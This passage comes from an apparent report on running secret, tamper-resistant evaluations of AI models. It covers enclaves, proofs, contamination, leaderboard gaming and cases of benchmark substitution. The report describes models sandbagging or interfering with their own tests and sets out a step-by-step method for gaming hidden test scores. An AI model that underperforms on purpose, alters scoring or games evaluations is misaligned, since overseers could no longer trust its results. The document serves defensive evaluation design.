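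Enclaves are much slower without an AI chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that had only ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor, or GPU. The enclave itself therefore only about doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest. (The paper's introduction puts the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much.)

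The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 500 answers would take more than three days in the enclave. The compressed model in the enclave also scored lower on a general-knowledge test, with 51.4% against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, partly because of compression and partly because of a difference in context size. If only B had to compress its model to fit, the comparison with A and C would be unfair.

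Unlike the Gemini trial, *Attestable Audits* has the enclave publish a signed statement in a public log that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. Customers could later use the statement to check that the model they are talking to is the one the evaluator tested.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof with each answer, which anyone can check to confirm that the answer came from the committed weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied this method to whole benchmarks, with models up to medium-sized transformers. To save time, developers could publish results immediately and prove them later, only if a user challenged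 them.

Proofs for large language models used to be impractically slow but are now much faster. One earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, according to *DiFR* (2025). In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If each of the 500 questions used 4,096 tokens including the answer, the proofs would take about 13 hours and cost $32 at Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof.

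Sable does not hide the weights completely, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. Sable also has to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. One converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, although two other converted models scored within two percentage points of their originals on standard tests.

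Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, but by default each proof confirms only one token of the reply. Its commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. The design for commercial APIs in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this kind of limit.

None of this keeps the questions secret, because the developer has to read a question to run its model on it. A, B and C could use a proof to show that an answer came from the agreed model, but they would still need an enclave to protect the test.

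### An open model as the auditor

An enclave can also run a model that does the checking. Both parties choose an open model, write its instructions together and agree on what it may report. The model then reads one party's secret files and gives the other party only the kind of answer they agreed on.

At the start of the evaluation, A, B and C want to check that the 500 questions stay within the agreed subjects, but they aren't allowed to see the questions. An open model in an enclave could read them all and answer yes or no. If the answer is wrong, the monitor can appeal by giving the model more context, again inside the enclave.

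The enclave guarantees which model ran, but not that the model judged correctly. Because the model is public, a dishonest test writer could practise on an identical copy until they find wording that makes it approve a forbidden question. Duddu and He stress that a model can also reveal secrets in its answers. They train the model not to repeat confidential text and use a separate program to rephrase any answer that still reveals secrets. These defences reduced the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. Limiting the output to yes or no is simpler and safer when that is enough.

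| Method | What it hides | Measured cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party's machine | Weights and questions, but not from the third party | 0.05298 seconds per question (Rajore and colleagues) | The third party |
| Enclave with a GPU | Weights and questions | 0.05354 seconds per question (Rajore and colleagues) | The chip makers and the approved code |
| Enclave without a GPU | Weights and questions | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | The chip maker and the approved code |
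| Multi-party computation | Weights and questions, but not the architecture | 12.269 seconds and 39 gigabytes per question (Rajore and colleagues) | The other party to run the agreed code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights only | 41 to 50 times the model's own running time, in a version that does not fully hide the weights (Solberg) | The cryptography and the proof software |

### One enclave each for A, B and C

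The monitor can rent three enclaves from a cloud provider that has no stake in any of the three developers. Each enclave holds one developer's model and a copy of the same 500 questions. This is simpler than sharing one enclave, because each developer would then want to approve the others' code.

The monitor first writes the evaluation program, using mock models from developers A, B and C. All three approve the program because it will test their rivals too. Only the monitor reviews each developer's inference code, so no developer sees another's.

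The monitor then puts the questions, answer key and settings into one file, adds a long random number and gives everyone the file's hash. The random number stops a developer from guessing a question and checking the guess against the hash. Each enclave signs a report that includes the hash of the file it received. If the three hashes match, A, B and C know they all took the same test, although none of them has seen it.

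A checks its own enclave before sending its weights. The monitor checks all three enclaves before sending the questions. The enclaves then run the test on the same day, so a leak from one would come too late to help another developer.

The parties should decide in advance how much information leaves the enclaves. If the answers are short enough for a program to mark, each enclave can send the monitor only 500 marks, each right or wrong. The monitor needs these marks for the question-by-question comparison, but it sends each developer only its total. That total, between 0 and 500, carries at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits of information. Even if B had hidden malicious code in its software, its score could reveal no more than 9 bits about the questions, far less than a single sentence. The code might leak more in other ways, such as through how long the run takes, so the monitor should also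 release the scores at a fixed time.

Longer answers need human graders or a grading model. The monitor's human graders would see what B's model wrote, as AVERI's staff did with Gemini. A grading model could stay inside the enclave, but all three developers would have to accept its grades. Appeals are also harder, because a developer can't see the question it wants to dispute. The appeal panel would have to examine the question on the developer's behalf.

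Using three enclaves makes a leak more likely, because each contains all the questions and breaking into any one exposes the whole test. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%.

### Tests with tools, long runs or many machines

In many current tests, a model acts as an agent that searches the web, writes programs or uses other software. An enclave that cuts the model off from the network makes this difficult. If the agent searches the live web, its search terms may reveal the question. The monitor can put copies of the websites and tools inside the enclave instead, but then the parties have much more code to approve, and the agent works in a less realistic setting. Isolation also makes the agent less likely to break into somebody else's computer.

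Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge proofs cover only the language model's calculation, not the tools it uses. A dishonest provider could invent the result of a web search, and the proof of the model's reply would still be valid.

Long runs give the enclave's host more power. If the host switches the enclave off, the chip destroys the memory key and hours of work may be lost. The monitor should therefore be the host, and the evaluation program should save encrypted copies of its progress that a new enclave can open after passing the same checks.

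Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop an agent from tampering with its own test, because altered software would no longer match the approved hash. But the chip measures software as it loads, so changes the agent made later might go unnoticed unless the enclave kept repeating the measurement.

The largest models need many machines, which must check one another before sharing data. Google already does this in Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini while keeping users' data private. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), the machines verify one another and encrypt the traffic between them. However, they check each other against Google's internal reference values, so an outside evaluator would need another way to confirm what is running. The 2024 trial's report also identified a risk that the timing of messages between machines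 could reveal something about a model's design.

The think tank Pour Demain has tested an open model this way. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in enclave mode while recording the model's internal activity. The enclave made this 33% to 38% slower, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. The slowdown in ordinary use is only about 5% to 7%.

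Most of the difference comes from the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPUs. Normally the processor sends one instruction per token, telling the GPU to replay a saved sequence of operations. The recording tool requires the processor to send hundreds of separate instructions, and each must cross the encrypted link. A, B and C would not have this problem with a test that only needs answers. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that enclaves are typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

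### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are better at stopping a curious administrator than a skilled attacker who can open the machine. Schnabl and colleagues' view that encrypted memory would also keep out physical attackers now seems too optimistic. The AViD report says that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks that extract secrets or bypass the safeguards. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's paper on the H100 states that the chip's protection doesn't cover such attacks.

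The worst case is the theft of a chip's signing key. The thief could make an ordinary computer produce a report that appears to come from a genuine enclave. A would check the report, find nothing wrong and send its weights to a machine the thief can read.

Such an attack needs access to the hardware, so the monitor should choose a data centre that none of the developers controls and ask for locked enclosures that detect tampering. It should also refuse chips with known flaws. Because a developer can't take back stolen weights the way a test writer can replace leaked questions, A, B and C would be wise to start with models they have already released. They should keep their most valuable unreleased models out of shared enclaves until the hardware has a better security record.

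## Preventing tests and trade secrets from leaking or being copied

An enclave can keep the 500 questions secret while the models answer them, but A, B and C also have to protect the questions in the weeks before and after. Questions can leak through a developer's API, examples in a published report or people who change jobs. Each score the monitor gives out also reveals a little about the answer key. The models' answers need protection too, because a rival can train on them.

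### How much a leaked test raises a score

Test material has often ended up in training data. Truong and colleagues recount an informal check in 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. Neither finding measures how much advantage a given leak provides.

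In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how a leaked test affects scores. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and deliberately mixed up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test called MATH into the training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

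The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct solutions, word by word. Almost every model trained on a single copy of the test assigned them a higher probability than an uncontaminated model was predicted to reach even with unlimited computing power. That prediction extrapolates from a curve fitted to five small models, so the comparison deserves little weight. But it does suggest that a model can absorb something from a leak before its score changes.

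A, B and C sell models that may be thousands of times larger, so these results don't directly measure their risk. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the training text. An accidental leak of 500 questions would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training data. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, but Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more training on fresh text diluted the effect. An engineer who deliberately trains a finished model on the leaked questions avoids most of that dilution. Deliberate copying is therefore probably the greater danger, though a full-scale experiment to confirm this would cost too much.

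The monitor can use a sharp drop in scores on altered problems as an alarm. It rewrites 100 questions with different numbers or details but the same difficulty, then compares each model's scores on the two versions. For a model that gets 83% right, a 10-point gap would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With three developers each tested four times a year, there would be a false alarm roughly every three years, so an alarm should lead to an investigation, not a punishment.

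Another possible check is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. This check is harder to use on commercial models because some APIs don't let users change the temperature.

### Questions, examples and people

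After testing a model over an API, the monitor should assume that the developer has the questions, regardless of the contract's terms on logs. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, excludes models that may have been exposed to its prompts this way, according to Truong and colleagues.

Published examples help readers judge a test, but developers will train on them. Epoch AI has made 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public and normally leaves them out of its scores. It also publishes full records of models' attempts at the public problems, which let outsiders inspect the settings without seeing the private problems. The monitor should write its examples separately from the live questions, because an example built from the same template as 20 live questions gives away much of those 20.

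A former employee of the monitor is unlikely to remember 500 questions word for word, but could easily tell C about the subjects, the grading and the places where B's model failed. Waiting periods between jobs reduce this risk, and so does limiting what each person sees. If 25 writers prepare 20 questions each and see only their own before the test, one indiscreet writer can expose only 4% of the questions. The few people who must see the whole set, such as the editor who removes duplicates, need the strictest employment terms.

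### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer can also learn about a secret test from its own scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to beat a test of yes-or-no questions without understanding any of them:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least half.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote among those lists.

Each remaining list agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 500 questions, 100 attempts would raise a guesser's score from 50% to about 60%, and 500 attempts would raise it to about 71%. The guesser would still score 50% on new questions.

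If B's model has to answer questions that B has never seen, B can't submit lists of answers, but it can still submit a version of the model, see the score, keep the changes that seemed to help and try again. This is slower, and B may do it without intending to cheat.

ImageNet, a contest in which software recognises objects in photographs, allowed only two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The organisers explained that so many attempts let a team choose whichever of several similar programs happened to score best, and use the test results to guide its research. They asked Baidu not to take part for 12 months.

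Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a mistake but also defended it. AIwire (2015) quotes his argument that the rule applied to each person, so the team, whose paper had five authors, could have submitted about 260 times. Even on that reading, the team could make only ten submissions a week, but it had made more than 40 in five days in March. Baidu dismissed Wu that June.

### The best of 27

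A developer can gain from extra attempts even if it learns nothing from them, because it can publish only the best one, as with the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error on 500 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or 64.4%. Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the gain would be about 2.2 points, still enough to reverse a close ranking.

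*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) traced the 27 variants to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see what a developer could gain from testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

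Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so chance explains the difference. That is true, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores exploits such chance differences. Arena also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing raised scores by about 100 points. The objection is fair, and the paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another.

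Arena estimates that a developer testing 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote. This is reassuring for a leaderboard that gets new prompts every day, but not for a monitor with 500 fixed questions. A score inflated by luck on those questions stays inflated until the monitor tests the winning variant on different questions.

The two sides also disagree about how much Arena's data helps developers. Developers can see the prompts that users send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes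 on the leaderboard. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. It is still a useful warning for A, B and C, whose test also has fixed questions.

The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allow several private variants. But Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

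### Giving out less information

Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. The first rule is more important, because if B tested three equally good variants on the 500 questions and published only the best, its score would still be about 1.9 points too high on average, assuming independent errors.

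The monitor can reveal less by rounding the scores, but the rounding has to be coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works whenever scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 500 questions that is about 4.5 points, so the monitor would have to round to the nearest 10 points for the proof not to apply. This would hide most of the differences customers want to see. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, got no protection from rounding to five decimal places.

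Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again and can't tell whether the latest change helped a little or did harm. In one version, the new score must exceed the previous best by more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two entries. If B's new model and its previous best are marked differently on 60 of the 500 questions, the new one must get at least eight more right.

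With k attempts at a test of n questions, the Ladder's worst error grows roughly as (log k / n)<sup>1/3</sup>, whereas an ordinary scoreboard's error can grow as √(k/n). Ignoring constants, which these formulas omit, 100 attempts at 500 questions give 0.21 and 0.45, so neither formula guarantees much accuracy on such a small test. The Ladder has done better in practice. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, its scores stayed close to the true ones, while those from Kaggle's method drifted away. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten.

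A participant with many accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts like Baidu's could require about 30 times as many questions. The contract should therefore count attempts by the company, its subsidiaries and its contractors together.

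The Ladder also lets B keep its old score when its new release is worse. This matters more for products than for contests because it misleads customers. The monitor should use the Ladder only for private feedback between releases and score each release on separate questions.

If developers have practice questions, the monitor can also give feedback using the "reusable holdout" from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). B works on the practice questions as much as it likes and reports its score to the monitor, which compares it with B's score on the hidden questions. If the two scores are close, the monitor confirms only that. If they differ, B has probably tuned its model to the practice set, and the monitor returns the hidden-question score with random noise added. A confirmation reveals very little, so the monitor can answer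 a huge number of requests, provided that B doesn't overfit too often. This method would suit AILuminate, which is already divided into equal practice and private halves.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

A secret test can also lose people's trust without any proof of a leak. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't name OpenAI as the funder, because its contract didn't allow that without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but didn't yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Its staff denied using the problems to develop o3, but outsiders had no way to check.

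Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public about funding and access from the start. Its main practical remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions it withholds from OpenAI. This did not satisfy the economist Paul Romer, who wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that he wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. The 50 problems can't be used to test this because OpenAI receives the problem statements.

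The terms also treat rivals unequally. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the test's sole owner, and any developer can buy the programs that check the answers. Only OpenAI had bought them at launch. Mathematicians have not solved these problems, so there is no answer key to steal. A developer that buys the programs can make unlimited private attempts, but a correct solution is still a discovery. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it.

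Epoch AI followed this in September with *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 open problems that models must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Unsolved problems are a good way to avoid leaks in mathematics, but they can't replace the 500 questions. Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for Open Problems, and it thinks that at least 10% and perhaps up to 40% of them have no solution. Few other subjects have open questions whose answers a computer can check.

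### Copying a rival through its answers

The measures described so far protect the test writer. Developers, however, worry that their models' answers to a shared test will reach competitors, who could use them for distillation.

Developers reported large distillation campaigns against their public products in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Both companies produced their own counts, and both have a commercial interest in stricter rules against copying.

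Even 500 answers, far fewer than 16 million exchanges, can be valuable if they include the model's reasoning. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning text from a Gemini model, which greatly improved its results in competition mathematics. Answers from an unreleased model are also more valuable, because a rival can't get them by opening an ordinary account.

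Some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for this reason. The monitor may need the full reasoning to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. A, B and C should therefore show it to the monitor but not to each other, and the monitor should not quote it in any report.

An access key that stops working after a set number of queries keeps the loss small if the key is stolen. Four attempts at each of 500 questions take 2,000 queries, so a limit of 2,500 leaves some room for technical failures, and a thief could collect at most 2,500 answers.

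The contract should also forbid participants from training on anything they receive through the test, including excerpts in draft reports. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because C could collect similar answers from B's public product and nobody could easily tell which ones it had used. It is safer not to send C B's answers. The monitor could accidentally send A every answer from B and C by using a grading model on A's servers. It can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

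### Private questions and public scrutiny

This secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged FrontierMath's faulty problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar.

Truong and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, would keep a test's questions private but make its design public. They base this compromise on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

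Stanford's HELM publishes its prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can check the work, but any developer can also train on it. Scale AI's SEAL keeps its questions secret, but Scale AI also sells training data to developers. Its customers may have trained their models on similar material, and outsiders can't check whether they have.

Supporters of full openness say that hidden questions favour companies with special access, and that test writers should deal with contamination by adding new questions. FrontierMath shows that they are right about privileged access, but new questions can also contaminate training data once they are published. Others argue that models can memorise almost anything, so protecting the test matters more than letting outsiders repeat it. This would require the public to trust a monitor whose errors nobody else can find.

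Truong and colleagues' hybrid approach is better than either, except that it also keeps the scoring rules private. A, B and C can hardly accept a ranking if they don't know how the monitor calculates it. An economic model that Truong and colleagues cite offers a compromise. The monitor publishes two possible ways of weighting the subjects and picks one at random after the developers have submitted their models. Preparing for only one of them would be risky, so each developer has reason to improve in all the subjects.

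### When to retire and replace questions

The monitor also needs to replace questions before they leak and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check its work. It can divide the 500 questions into four blocks of 125 and replace the oldest block every quarter. Each new question is then used for four rounds. Any two consecutive rounds share 375 questions, which lets the monitor tell whether a score changed because of the model or because of the new questions.

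This takes 500 new questions a year if the models run in enclaves. If the monitor sends the questions through APIs, it should use each one in only one round. That takes 2,000 new questions a year and leaves no shared questions to link the scores between rounds. Avoiding the cost of writing 1,500 extra questions every year is a good reason to pay for the enclaves.

| When | What the monitor does |
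|---|---|
| Before the first round | Prepares 500 questions, a reserve of 125 and twins of 100 live questions |
| Every quarter | Retires the oldest 125 questions, adds 125 that no model has seen and writes twins for some of them |
| After any test through an API | Retires every question it sent |
| A model scores at least 10 points higher on the originals than on their twins | Investigates, and tests that model again on the reserve |
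| A live question appears online or in a developer's logs | Retires the whole block and rescores every developer without it |
| A question proves faulty | Removes it and rescores every developer |
| All three models answer a question correctly in two successive rounds | Replaces it with a harder one at the next quarterly change |
| Six months after retirement | Publishes the question, the answer and any corrections |

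The six-month delay leaves time for appeals and keeps the questions out of the training data of models already in development. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks should stay secret even after they are retired. The monitor can ask outside experts with security clearance to check the answers to those questions and publish how many errors they found.

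## Detecting tampering by developers and by the systems under test

Fresh questions stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but the monitor still has to run separate checks that the model being tested is the one B sells and that it is performing as well as it can. The monitor has to watch the AI system as well as the company, because in 2026 some models interfered with a test without anyone telling them to.

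### Four kinds of tampering

Substitution means that the developer submits one system for testing and sells another. Special preparation means that the developer submits the real system but makes it do better in the test than in ordinary use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Interference means changing the scoring or the records, so that even a well-designed test gives the wrong result.

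| Kind | What outsiders see | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The public product is worse than its score suggests, or has a different style | Compare the public product's answers with those of the tested model |
| Special preparation | Good results in the official test and poor ones in everyday use | Test under conditions the developer could not predict |
| Sandbagging | Oddly low scores on one subject, often a dangerous one, beside good scores on related subjects | Read the model's reasoning, or train it briefly on correct answers and see whether its score jumps |
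| Interference | Usually nothing, because the score looks normal | Score the test again from records that neither the developer nor the model could alter |

B could do any of these things. A model can also sandbag or interfere on its own, and B may not know about it.

### The customised Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Chatbot Arena, whose operator was then known as LMArena. The model came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users of the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard. LMArena then ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

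In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for public review. Meta had a partial defence because, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

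Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving for a start-up and had other complaints about Meta, but his account fits what users had already found.

Users could catch this substitution fairly easily because anyone could download the public model. If Meta had offered Llama 4 only through an API, it could have served the customised version until people stopped comparing. By September 2025, LMArena had a written policy of listing only generally available models. That rule excludes models the public can't get, but it doesn't prevent B from changing a model after the test and keeping its name.

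### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Special preparation is harder to spot because the tested product is genuine. Volkswagen's diesels were ordinary production cars whose software recognised the official test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, on a driving cycle published in advance, and measured clean exhaust. European Commission researchers reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but regulators did not trace any of the gap to cheating.

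The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, and engineers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The council wanted to know how diesels built for the strict American market performed on the road, and paid the engineers to drive three of them with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it on the road.

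Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. It then began to vary its tests. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. American regulators added tests that manufacturers could not predict, and from 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on real roads.

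The monitor can test B's public product with questions that look like ordinary customers' requests, sent at irregular times and in varied wording, and compare the results with the official score. A gap alone doesn't prove cheating, since everyday requests may be harder. But if A's and C's models do equally well in both settings and B's does not, B should have to explain why.

### Sochi and the sealed bottles

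At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the tampering took place after athletes had given their samples. Their urine was stored in bottles that were supposed to be impossible to open without visible damage. At night, staff at the anti-doping laboratory passed Russian athletes' bottles through a hole in the wall to security officers. The officers opened the bottles, and the urine was replaced with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier.

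The World Anti-Doping Agency had observers at the Games, and foreign experts worked in the laboratory. The observers praised the testing programme in their report, but they had seen only the procedures that the hosts let them see. The hosts controlled the building at night, and everyone trusted the caps on the sample bottles.

Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory, moved to the United States and told *The New York Times* about the scheme in May 2016. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer, then investigated for the agency. The stored bottles were by then in Lausanne, Switzerland, so his experts could examine them. The experts found scratches inside caps, salt levels impossible in human urine, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players.

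Punishing individuals was much harder than proving the scheme. The International Olympic Committee banned 43 Russian athletes, but in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 because the evidence against each one was too weak. After someone replaces the original evidence, even an innocent competitor may struggle to show what it contained.

Sports bodies responded by creating the International Testing Agency, which took over much of the testing that federations and event organisers had run themselves. A new sample bottle was less successful, and its maker stopped producing it shortly before the 2018 Games after reports that people could open it once it had been frozen.

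A locked log on B's servers has the same weakness as a sealed bottle in a building that B controls, so the monitor should copy each record to its own machines while the test is running. The Sochi scheme became public 27 months after the Games, so a monitor that deletes its logs after 12 months could miss a similar one. Keeping an encrypted copy for several years would be safer, if the developers agree.

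### Is the public model the one that was tested?

Comparing the public product's answers with the tested model's is not simple, because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice and honest companies often change settings that affect every answer.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious methods for detecting a substituted model, using open models. Asking a model for its name is almost useless, because the provider can instruct it to give another. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different models apart by their style with about 98% accuracy, but the same approach did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed, cheaper copy. A statistical comparison of two large sets of answers sometimes detected compression. But when the compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about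 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, gets better results by looking for individual answers that don't fit. The auditor runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model and calculates

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave it. H<sub>t</sub> is the expected surprisal at that position, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprisal. Changes in an honest provider's settings tend to shift z for all answers together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

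Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such combination it detected nothing, even with 400 requests.

The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which B won't hand over. But if B's tested model is already in an enclave, the monitor could send the public product's answers there for scoring and receive only the final count. The method would first need new calibration, because the trials used open models and answers of at most 400 tokens. A product that searches the web or hides its reasoning could look suspicious even if B had done nothing wrong.

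B can make the check much stronger by co-operating. A model's output is partly random, so *DiFR* has the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. A trusted copy of the model then produces the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, this method detected compression to four bits almost perfectly. It was less reliable at detecting small changes in settings when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

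A monitor can spend less by checking only whether the public model has changed since the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests one token every hour and records the probability the model gave it, at a cost of about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 services. Two of the providers said they could not share details. Many APIs don't reveal these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts whose answers can change greatly after even a tiny change in the model, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of that kind. Neither method can distinguish a harmless repair from a substitution, so the monitor should use them to decide when to test again.

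### Fingerprints and attestation

A fingerprint is a pattern of answers to chosen prompts that helps identify a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used fingerprints to check 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The study doesn't show that official providers also substitute models.

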